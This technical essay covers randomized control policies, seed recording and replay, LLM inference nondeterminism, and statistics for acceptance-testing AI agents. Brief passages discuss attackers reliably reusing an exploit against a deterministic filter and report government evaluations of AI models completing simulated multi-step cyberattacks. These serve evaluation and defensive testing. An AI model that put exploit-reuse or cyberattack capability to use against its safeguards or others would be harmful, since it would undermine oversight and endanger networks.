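Suppose a robot has 20 safe routes, 12 of them efficient, and its owner wants at least 75% of patrols to be efficient. A ceiling of 1/16 on the probability of each route is feasible, because it requires at least 16 safe routes and at least 0.75 × 16 = 12 efficient ones. A ceiling of 1/20 is not feasible, because it requires at least 0.75 × 20 = 15 efficient routes. The robot could meet that ceiling only by choosing evenly among all 20 safe routes, which would make only 60% of patrols efficient.

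The proof also gives a simple solution. The robot flips a biased coin to choose between the efficient routes and the others, then picks uniformly at random from that group. With a ceiling of 1/16, the robot chooses the efficient group with probability 3/4. Each of the 12 efficient routes then has probability 1/16 and each of the other 8 has probability 1/32, so a floor of up to 1/32 is also feasible.

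The counting conditions give the price of efficiency. For each share of efficient patrols, the table shows the lowest feasible ceiling and the entropy of the solution that reaches it:

| Efficient patrols | Lowest ceiling per route | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0% | 4.32 bits |
| 75% | 6.25% | 4.25 bits |
| 90% | 7.5% | 4.00 bits |
| 100% | 8.3% | 3.58 bits |

Requiring an efficient route every time raises an intruder's best chance of guessing the route from 5% to 8.3%. The owner has to state the ceiling on each route's probability explicitly, because the construction puts as much probability on the efficient routes as the limits allow. If the owner asks for efficient routes at least 75% of the time but sets the ceiling at 1/12, the robot will use only the 12 efficient routes.

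Real systems have too many routes to list. If a deterministic finite automaton describes each requirement, a program can count the permitted routes without listing them. Such an automaton reads a route one step at a time, stores a limited amount of information, and accepts or rejects the route at the end. The program works backward from the end and records the number of permitted ways to finish from each point.

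The robot can use the same counts to choose a route at random, with all 20 routes equally likely. At a junction where turning north leaves 15 ways to finish and turning east leaves 5, it turns north with probability 15/20, and it follows the same rule at every other junction. Exact counting is probably impractical for some other ways of writing requirements, and Fremont and colleagues use approximate methods for some of these cases.

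### Keeping the guarantee against an opponent

An opponent who moves during the patrol can close off routes, so counting the routes on the map no longer gives the right number. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) extends the problem to a policy that takes turns with an opponent. The hard constraint, the soft constraint and the ceiling must all hold whatever strategy the opponent uses.

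The count of possible outcomes is replaced by width, the largest number of distinct outcomes that the policy can keep possible against every opponent. To compute it, a program works backward from the end, adding the widths of the options at each of the policy's turns and taking the smallest width at each of the opponent's turns. Suppose a robot chooses the east or west wing, and an opponent then closes one of the two doors in that wing. This leaves 6 or 4 routes in the east wing, or 5 or 3 in the west wing. There are 18 possible outcomes, but the width is 4 + 3 = 7. The lowest ceiling that the robot can guarantee on the probability of any single outcome is therefore 1/7, not 1/18.

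The conditions are otherwise similar to the earlier ones. Without a floor, a solution exists exactly when the width of I is at least 1/ρ and the width of A is at least (1 − ε)/ρ. The solution is more complicated, because an opponent may leave more routes open than it would in the worst case. A policy that weights each move by the available routes can then break the soft constraint. Fremont and Seshia solve this by tracking how many routes the policy was originally going to use and ignoring any extra ones. The guarantee is for the worst case, and they show that no single policy can always do as well as possible against each particular opponent.

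One test of the method used a simulated patrol drone that shared a 7-by-7 grid with another drone. The patrol drone had to visit four places within 30 moves without a collision, assuming that the other drone could not enter five central squares. The probability that it visited none of the four places twice had to be at least 3/4. The lowest ceiling the program could guarantee on the probability of any single outcome was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so the patrol drone could keep about 450 billion outcomes possible against any opponent.

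### Choosing what must be unpredictable

Capping the probability of each route at a tiny value doesn't guarantee that an intruder will be surprised, because an intruder rarely needs to know the whole route. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can pass through either a large room, with a million possible paths, or a small one, with a thousand. If the robot chooses evenly among all the paths, no path has a probability above one in a million, but an intruder who hides in the small room will avoid the robot 99.9% of the time.

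Gittis and colleagues therefore let the designer label each path by the feature that matters, such as the room, and set a minimum and maximum probability for each label. The designer also sets separate limits on the probability of each path within a label. They replace the soft constraint with a maximum average cost, because a yes-or-no limit on cost treats a slightly late patrol the same as a very late one. Their method first makes the lowest-cost paths within each label as likely as the limits permit, then does the same for the lowest-cost labels. If the average cost still exceeds the maximum, no solution exists.

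In one experiment, a delivery robot on a 6-by-6 grid had to recharge at one of three stations, where an attacker might be waiting. Without labels, all the sampled routes used the station with the lowest cost to reach, and the average cost was 8.7. With each station's probability kept between 0.3 and 0.4, the robot used the three almost equally, and the average cost rose to 21.4. The increase probably overstates how much varying the station adds to the cost, because the second policy also maximized entropy within a cost limit of 30, while the first minimized cost within its limits.

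The computation was also slow. On a 64-core machine, the exact methods took seven to nine hours on this small grid and did not finish within 24 hours on a 7-by-7 grid. An approximate method took under an hour on the larger grid but gave much looser guarantees about the probability of each path. A designer may therefore know exactly which distribution to require but be unable to compute a policy that satisfies it exactly.

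### When the surroundings are random too

Another weakness of a ceiling on each path's probability is that chance in the environment can be enough to meet it. Suppose a robot always makes the same choices, but wind pushes it onto one of 1,000 equally likely paths. No path has a probability above 1/1,000, so the robot meets a ceiling of 1/1,000 without making any random choices. In *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection to earlier work on lane changes and household power use. They argue that the ceiling in both cases is trivial to meet because it applies to indefinitely long paths.

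Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replace the ceiling on each path with a floor on causal entropy, which measures the randomness in the policy's own choices. Causal entropy is the entropy of each action, given everything that has happened before it, added up over the run. The wind contributes nothing, so the robot that always makes the same choices scores zero. The floor must hold against every strategy of the opponent, and the method also allows for environments that are partly random and partly adversarial. They show that when the environment has no randomness, an entropy floor can replace the ceiling without changing which problems have a solution.

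When no opponent is present, maximizing the entropy plus λ times the probability of success gives the best trade-offs between the two. Here λ is the weight on success, not the floor on a route's probability as before. In the simplest case, one action always succeeds and the other always fails, and the policy chooses the successful action with probability e^λ/(1 + e^λ). At λ = 0 it succeeds half the time, with 1 bit of entropy. At λ = 1.1 it succeeds 75% of the time with 0.81 bits, and at λ = 3 it succeeds 95% of the time with 0.28 bits. Varying λ traces the whole trade-off curve, and a customer can choose a point on it. An opponent makes the calculation harder, because the policy has to adjust λ as the opponent moves.

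Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to test a new delivery drone for certification by flying a second drone around it. The test drone should never cause a collision, should visit four houses within ten minutes at least 80% of the time, and should otherwise be as unpredictable as possible, so that the test isn't biased toward a few situations. If the regulator modeled the new drone as fully adversarial, the test drone would have to keep its distance, and the test would be too easy. A purely random model would need exact probabilities, which the regulator could get only by testing the new drone extensively first. The researchers therefore allow ranges of probabilities. In their experiment, the new drone reversed direction at each house with a probability between 1% and 2%.

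They computed policies for the test drone on grids from 4-by-4 to 7-by-7, with 6 to 18 moves for each drone. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model. To simplify the experiment, they moved the ban on collisions into the soft constraint, so a policy could meet its target even with some collisions. A regulator would have to restore the hard constraint before flying real drones. They also did not test whether varied flights find more faults than fixed ones, so the benefit of the extra randomness for testing remains an assumption.

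## Controlling seeds and replaying runs

A requirement on a distribution concerns thousands of runs, but a developer who wants to know why one run failed needs to replay that run. Replay means reproducing a recorded run exactly by restoring its inputs, seed and software. This is possible in principle because a randomized program is a deterministic function of its input and seed. The guard's seed, for example, fixes the whole sequence of doors.

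Language models work the same way. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws a number between 0 and 1 to choose one. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. These divide the line from 0 to 1 at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, so a draw of 0.45 selects the third token. If two copies of a model start with the same text, compute the same probabilities and use the same draws, they choose the same first token, so they have the same text at the second step, and so on to the end.

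### What to record

A seed restores only the random draws. An agent that handles refunds also reads a database, checks the date and uses other software, none of which depends on the seed. The following list combines advice from Hydari and Iqbal with a logging specification from Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*:

| What can change a run | What to record or restore |
|---|---|
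| Random draws | The seed, the generator and the sampling settings |
| The model's input | The full text the model received, including instructions, memory and retrieved documents |
| Tools | Every call and every response |
| Surroundings | The files, database entries and clock times that the system read |
| Control software | The versions of the parser and validation rules, and any retries or timeouts |
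| Model and hardware | The model version, numerical precision, software versions, type and number of processors, and batch size |

Replaying a run that issued a refund should not pay the customer twice, so Mahale asks developers to label each tool as safe or unsafe to run again. For an unsafe tool, the replay can return the recorded response, but only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If a modified agent looks up a different order, no recorded response exists, and the tester needs a copy of the database from the time of the original run.

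The same seed can also lead to different choices if a program changes how it uses its draws. Suppose the guard's seed produces 0.31, 0.82 and 0.07, and a new version of the software draws an extra number each night to choose a break time. On the first night it uses 0.31 for the door and 0.82 for the break, so on the second night it uses 0.07 for the door and goes to A instead of B. Every later choice may change as well. Mahale recommends computing each draw from the identity of the run and the step instead of taking the next number in a sequence. An extra draw for the break then does not change the door choices. Developers can easily build this in at the start, but they can't add it to runs that have already happened.

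### Why the same seed can give different text

Setting a language model's temperature to zero makes it always choose the most probable token. The seed should then have no effect, because the software makes no random draws. Thinking Machines Lab tested this assumption in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

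The differences begin with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's probability. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one has the higher probability.

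Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and they split up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. A user who sends the same request twice may therefore get different answers if the server is busier the second time. Many engineers blamed such differences on parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the main cause, since multiplying the same matrices repeatedly on the same processor gave identical results.

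Rounding differences can also change the output of random sampling, because a draw can fall close to the boundary between two tokens. One changed token is usually enough to change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers to requests run alone with its answers to the same requests run in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also affect the output. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, since an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

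Image generators have this problem too. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six of them with fixed prompts and seeds. Repeating a run with the same batch reproduced every image exactly, but generating an image in a batch instead of alone nearly always changed it. The exception was HiDream-O1, which was unaffected at two of the three numerical precisions they tried. Most of the changed images were just as good as the originals, but one model drew the wrong digits on a scoreboard when the image was generated in a batch and the right ones when it was generated alone. A verdict rule that checks the score would therefore pass one image and fail the other. Moving another model, Janus-Pro, to a different type of processor changed all 100 images.

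Conde and colleagues also kept Janus-Pro's batch size at eight while changing the other prompts and the order of the batch. The four images they tracked stayed the same. This suggests that some systems may only need to record the batch size and not other users' requests, but four images from one model are weak evidence.

### The cost of repeatable output

The most direct remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the server's low-level routines (kernels), and all 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 42 seconds on the fastest deterministic version, though the lab had not tried hard to optimize its kernels. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has since adopted the method, according to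 LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

These kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang, with eleven requests in progress, produced 931 tokens per second normally and 415 when one request required deterministic output. In offline runs over large sets of requests, the deterministic mode cut throughput by 24% to 36%.

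LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed and then checks them in groups. The groups have a fixed size, which keeps the order of the additions constant. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. Users see only checked tokens. When one of eleven requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be deterministic, it recomputed up to 11% of the tokens, depending on the workload.

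CoRun (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CORUN*) instead keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches, padded with dummy entries when there are too few requests. It delivered 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels of the kind Thinking Machines Lab wrote. On a nearly idle server, the dummy entries waste so much work that CoRun can be slower than those kernels, so it suits large test campaigns better than a service with few users.

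CoRun also attaches the generator's state to each request, so a request keeps its own random draws when it moves within a batch. Zhao and colleagues tested this with random sampling at temperature 0.6, using 32 prompts on each of three models. Every prompt gave the same output alone and in a batch of 32. They generated at most eight tokens per prompt, whereas the texts about Feynman diverged only at token 103. The probabilities of the chosen tokens also had to match exactly, which made the test more sensitive than its length suggests. Still, a tester who relies on long outputs should repeat the test at full length. The guarantee does not cover a change of hardware, kernel version, numerical format or the number of processors that share the model.

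An operator who cannot use any of these methods can record the tokens the model chose. A developer can then feed the recorded text to the rest of the system and reproduce a faulty tool call without running the model again. This helps diagnose faults in the surrounding software, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a changed prompt.

### Debugging and comparing versions

A recorded seed lets a developer reproduce a rare failure in one run, such as the guard software's crash after ten A's in a row. Developers can also keep the seeds of past failures as regression tests and rerun them after every change. But if a repair changes how the program uses its draws, the old seed may no longer produce ten A's, and the test will pass even though the fault remains. The regression test should therefore store the ten door choices as well as the seed.

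Replay can help a developer find the step that caused a failure. The developer changes one step, keeps the later random draws the same and checks whether the outcome changes. Mahale worked through a four-step example in which using new draws after the changed step made an irrelevant step look exactly as important as the decisive one. With the original draws, the irrelevant step had no effect, but the decisive step also seemed to have none in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects canceled out. A developer should therefore check several runs before ruling out a step.

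Using the same draws can also make it much cheaper to compare two versions of a policy. Suppose an intruder always tries door A. The old guard goes to A when the draw is below 0.50, and the new guard does so when it is below 0.42. The true difference is 8 percentage points. If both guards use the same draws, they behave differently only when a draw falls between 0.42 and 0.50, so most of the luck cancels out. Write X and Y for the two guards' results on one night, with 1 for a stopped attempt and 0 for a failure. The variance of the difference is

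Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is zero for separate draws and positive if the two guards tend to succeed on the same nights. The standard error in this table is the typical size of the error in the estimated difference:

| Draws | Variance per night | Standard error after 100 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each guard | 0.494 | 7.0 points |
| The same for both | 0.074 | 2.7 points |
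| The same, but the new guard goes to A when the draw is 0.58 or higher | 0.914 | 9.6 points |

With shared draws, 100 nights give about the same precision as 670 nights with separate draws. In the last row, the new guard still chooses A 42% of the time, but never on the same night as the old guard. The covariance is therefore negative, and sharing the draws makes the comparison less precise.

Language models lose much of the benefit of shared random draws once their texts differ. A small increase in one token's probability shifts the boundaries of all the tokens listed after it, so the same draw may select a different token. In Mahale's test with artificial probabilities for 32 tokens, the two distributions overlapped by 82%, but using the same draws for both produced the same token only 41% of the time. With 100,000 tokens and a similar overlap, agreement fell as low as 0.4%.

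A method called maximal coupling achieves the full 82%. If the first version chose a token with probability p and the second version gives that token probability q, the second version repeats the choice with probability q/p, or always if q is larger than p. When it does not repeat the choice, it draws from the tokens whose probability has risen, in proportion to the rise. The method requires both versions' probabilities at every step, and Mahale has not tried it on a language model. Testers should calculate the standard error from the paired differences they observe instead of assuming that shared seeds have reduced it.

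### The limits of fixed seeds

A passing run with one seed is a single sample of the policy's behavior. If a policy fails on 2% of runs, a run with a randomly chosen seed will pass 98% of the time, and replaying that seed 1,000 times adds no information about the failure probability.

Developers can also tune a policy to a known set of seeds, even by accident. A policy that fails on 5% of runs has only an 8% chance of passing 50 fresh seeds. But if a developer tries ten versions that differ in ways that reshuffle the results without making the policy any better, the chance that at least one version passes all 50 seeds is 55%. The developer may believe that the successful version fixed something. To prevent this, the tester should choose new seeds after the developer has frozen the policy. Old seeds remain useful for checking known failures but not for estimating how often the policy fails.

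Seeds used in deployment need more protection than test seeds, because an opponent who learns them can predict every choice. This makes replay logs a target. If every run gets a fresh, unpredictable seed, a leaked log exposes past runs but not future ones. An opponent could guess run and step numbers, so any calculation that derives draws from them must also include a secret. The section on checking individual draws discusses how to prove afterward that a draw was fair when the seed is kept secret.

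### Whether deterministic testing hides risk

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic output should not be the default goal for language models. They say a model represents a distribution of answers, so testing one answer per prompt hides how it behaves. They report that such tests systematically underestimate risk, because rare but dangerous answers appear only when testers sample repeatedly and vary the prompts.

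Testing at temperature zero can miss failures that occur under ordinary sampling. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and complies 2% of the time. At temperature zero it always refuses, however often the test is repeated. With ordinary sampling, 100 runs have an 87% chance of revealing at least one failure. The section on model checking describes a policy that was safe only in its deterministic version. Testing at temperature zero can also exaggerate the risk. If the most probable answer is harmful but has only a 40% chance, the test reports failure every time, although the model would be safe in most ordinary runs.

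These examples are a reason not to test at temperature zero when the deployed system samples, but they are not a reason to avoid deterministic servers. Joshi and colleagues include "no sampling" in their definition of bitwise determinism, the strictest kind of repeatability, but CoRun reproduced sampled outputs exactly at temperature 0.6. A tester can run 1,000 different seeds on a deterministic server, observe the distribution of answers and replay any failure.

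An unpredictable server is also a poor substitute for sampling. Rounding differences mostly matter when two tokens are nearly tied, so they would almost never make a model comply when it has a 98% chance of refusing. The 80 texts about Feynman show that the server varied, but their frequencies are weak evidence of how often the model would produce each text when sampling.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism lets an attacker reuse an exploit reliably. This is true of a deployed system that always gives the same answer, such as a fixed filter that lets the same harmful request through every time. A system that samples with a fresh secret seed for each request doesn't give the attacker that reliability, and its operator can still replay the attack from the log.

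## How many runs an acceptance test needs

One seed gives one sample of a policy's behavior, so a certifier has to decide how many fresh seeds to run and how many failures to allow. An acceptance test is a rule, set before the first run, that fixes the number of runs and which results lead to acceptance or rejection.

The idea of an acceptance test comes from factory inspection. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling in the 1920s, and the US military used it on bullets during World War II. Inspectors couldn't fire every bullet and still have some to ship, so they tested a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the whole lot on the result. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes such a plan with two numbers: n, the sample size, and c, the largest number of defective items that still allows acceptance. In a test of a policy, n is the number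 of runs and c is the largest number of failed runs allowed.

### From a tolerable failure rate to a number of runs

Suppose a customer wants a refund agent that fails on fewer than 5% of runs. The tester first limits the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad policy. If the plan allows no failures, a policy with failure probability p passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants that probability to be at most 5% when p is 5%. The smallest n that works is 59, which gives 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.

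For a limit of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 runs. If all 299 pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. A limit of one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, so for failures that rare the tester needs the methods in the next section.

The other danger is the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good policy. A policy that fails on 1% of runs has one-fifth of the failure rate the customer allows, but the 59-run plan, which permits no failures, rejects it about 45% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, a policy would need a failure probability below about one in 1,150.

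A tester can treat good policies more fairly by forgiving some failures and making more runs. Each plan in this table accepts a policy that fails 5% of the time with a probability of at most 5%:

| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of rejecting a policy that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |
| 4 | 181 | 4% |

If both risks must be 5% or less, the tester needs 181 runs and can forgive four failures.

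The operating characteristic curve shows a plan's probability of accepting a policy for every possible failure probability. Here are some points on the curves of three plans:

| True failure probability | 59 runs, 0 failures allowed | 181 runs, 4 allowed | 299 runs, 0 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.8% | 22% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% | 5% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | 0.2% |
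| 3% | 17% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | under 0.1% |

No plan with a practical number of runs has a curve that drops straight from 100% to zero at the limit. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, therefore has the user choose a failure rate that the test should usually accept, a higher one that it should usually reject, and the risk of a wrong decision at each. The number of runs depends largely on the gap between the two rates. If the refund agent's developer wanted the test to usually accept an agent with a true failure rate of 2% instead of 1%, the plan would grow from 181 runs to roughly 400.

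Acceptance tests with few runs can sound strict but be very weak. Suppose a policy must succeed in at least 8 of 10 runs, and the customer hopes this guarantees a success rate of 80%. A policy with a true success rate of 70% would pass this test 38% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 80% would fail it 32% of the time.

### Wald's sequential test

A test with a fixed number of runs wastes runs once the result is clear. If a policy fails five times in the first 20 runs of a 181-run test, the other 161 runs cannot change the result. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that uses the results so far to decide after every run whether to accept, reject or continue.

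After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the policy fails 5% of the time by their probability if it fails 1% of the time. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With both error risks set at 5%, the tester rejects the policy when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

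A policy that never fails passes after 72 runs, because 0.96 (before rounding) raised to the 72nd power is just below 1/19. One failure delays acceptance to run 112, and two failures in the first eight runs lead to rejection. A perfect policy needs more runs under Wald's test than under the 59-run plan. However, the 59-run plan rejects a policy at its first failure, while Wald's test can still accept a good policy after one.

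Wald's approximate formulas give an average of about 107 runs for a policy that fails 1% of the time and 64 for one that fails 5% of the time, compared with 181 for the fixed plan. The exact averages are somewhat higher, because a failure usually carries the ratio past 19. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer runs on average. The international standards body ISO (2006) gives this saving as the main advantage of its sequential plans, which suit products with so few defects that fixed plans would need prohibitively large samples.

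The proof of optimality covers only policies that fail at exactly one of the two chosen rates. Testing a policy that fails 2.5% of the time takes about 130 runs on average, and a test can by chance continue well past 181. A tester who needs a maximum length should set it in advance and recalculate the error risks, because cutting the test short changes them. Doing hundreds of runs in parallel also reduces the saving, because many will already have started by the time the test can stop.

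The test is designed so that either verdict is acceptable when the failure rate is between 1% and 5%. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues consider Wald's test sound provided that the customer accepts this indifference region (*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, 2024). A customer who would be unhappy with a failure rate of 3% must therefore lower the upper rate, which requires more runs.

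### Estimating the failure probability

An acceptance test answers a yes-or-no question. Sometimes the customer wants an estimate instead, perhaps to calculate how much money to set aside for failed refunds. An estimate takes many more runs.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper limit on the number of runs needed. A tester who wants to estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a chance δ of being further off, needs no more than ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, rounded up. For one percentage point at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the limit is 18,445 runs. Halving ε quadruples the limit.

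The formula works for every possible failure probability but requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. They calculate that it needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision and confidence. The worst case is a policy that fails half the time, and the interval is much narrower when failures are rare.

To calculate the interval for 3 successes in 10 runs, the tester asks which success probabilities make that result too surprising. At a success probability of 65%, three or fewer successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, so 65% is the upper limit. At 7%, three or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, so 7% is the lower limit. For s successes in k runs, the limits are

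lower = B(δ/2; s, k − s + 1) and upper = B(1 − δ/2; s + 1, k − s),

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, a function available in most statistical software. The lower limit is 0 if there are no successes, and the upper limit is 1 if there are no failures. An acceptance test needs only an upper limit on the failure probability, so the tester can put the whole 5% on that side. No failures in 299 runs then gives an upper limit just below 1%, in agreement with the acceptance plan.

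### Why common approximations fail

Many textbooks give a simpler interval, also named after Wald but unrelated to his sequential test: p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), where p̂ is the observed share of failures in k runs. If a policy fails 1% of the time, 100 runs will produce no failures about 37% of the time. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, which would mean that the policy never fails. Across all possible results of the 100 runs, this nominal 95% interval contains the true failure rate only about 63% of the time.

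Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound only if it reaches its stated confidence level for every possible true probability. Several better approximations, including the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, reach it only on average over all probabilities. They can fall below it when the true probability is near 0 or 1, as it usually is in certification.

They then surveyed statistical model checkers, programs that estimate a probability by simulating a model many times. Eight tools could work with a fixed number of runs. Five of them used a sound method by default, and three of those five used the wasteful Hoeffding-type formula. Ten tools could choose the number of runs to meet a precision set by the user, but only two of them used a sound method.

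Most of the unsound tools in the second group recalculated an interval as the runs accumulated and stopped when it was narrow enough. This fails even with Clopper-Pearson intervals. An interval is narrower when the observed failure rate is close to zero, so the tool is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Budde and colleagues instead calculate the worst-case number of runs in advance. They also allow a two-step method that uses part of the permitted error for a rough first estimate, which then sets the number of remaining runs.

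Testing a requirement on an average takes more care than testing one on a probability. Suppose the delivery robot's trips always take between 10 and 30 minutes, and the tester wants to estimate the average to within one minute. Hoeffding's formula, multiplied by the square of the 20-minute range, gives 738 trips at 95% confidence. For analyzing the completed trips, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the whole observed distribution. The resulting interval for the average is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

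If the loss from a single run has no upper limit, no number of runs alone can give an upper limit on the average loss, because a very rare run could contribute most of it. Even with a known maximum, the usual normal approximation can fail badly. Budde and colleagues tested it on a model where a rare event accounted for the whole average and often didn't occur in 500 runs. The 95% confidence interval contained the true average only 39% of the time.

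### How much agents vary

Developers of AI agents often use far fewer runs than these calculations require. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the consequences on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software. They combined three language models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, 60,000 runs in total.

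A developer who ran each task once could have obtained any of ten scores for the same agent. The best and worst of the ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, and one agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

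To find out how many rounds of the benchmark a comparison needs, a tester can use the approximation

n = 16σ²/d²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score from round to round and d is the difference to detect. With n rounds for each agent, the test will detect a true difference of d about 80% of the time, and two equally good agents will appear different 5% of the time. At the typical standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement takes 9 rounds per agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. With 500 tasks in a round, 36 rounds amount to 18,000 runs for each agent. Many published improvements of 2 or 3 points rest on one round, so a lucky draw could explain them.

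In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied repeated runs of a single task. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The program's score was the chance that it would rank a delayed flight above a punctual one, measured on a hidden set of one million flights. The main experiment paired three agents with two language models and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings.

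Among runs that followed the rules, the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, so repeated runs of the same pairing varied more than the averages did across pairings. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on the same model by averaging three runs of each, and the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated, using the same approximation, that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent to distinguish the best from the worst on one model. These figures apply to one task and to gaps chosen after seeing the results, but they show that three runs can establish little.

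Keeping the best rule-abiding program from three attempts, as judged on data the agents could see, raised the typical hidden score by 0.0081. A team that needs only one good program can therefore benefit from a few attempts, but it cannot conclude much from them about which agent to buy.

### Success at least once and success every time

Two common measures summarize repeated attempts. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent succeeds c times in m attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

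pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 6 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

A customer should choose the measure that matches the intended use. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run every attempt against reliable tests and discard the failures. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that issues refunds, because it can't retry after paying the wrong person. Accepting such an agent on its pass@3 score would be a mistake, since pass@3 counts a task as passed even if two of the three attempts fail.

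Comparing the two measures also shows whether failures are concentrated on particular tasks. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues succeeded on 34.4% of attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the agent was reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others.

### What ten attempts can show

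Government testers also work with small numbers of runs, because each one can be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of the model and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

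The 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are about 7–65% for 3 of 10 and 26–88% for 6 of 10. They overlap widely, but intervals can overlap even when the true success rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. If the two Mythos versions' nine successes had fallen at random among their 20 attempts, either version would have led by at least three successes about 37% of the time, so these results alone are weak evidence of improvement. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to reliably distinguish true rates of 30% and 60%.

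It would be equally wrong to conclude that the versions perform alike. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) warn that comparisons of AI agents that look for security holes may miss a real difference when there are few runs. AISI also had other evidence of a difference, because the newer version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. The number of steps completed also gives more information than a pass or fail. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for the next best model at the time.

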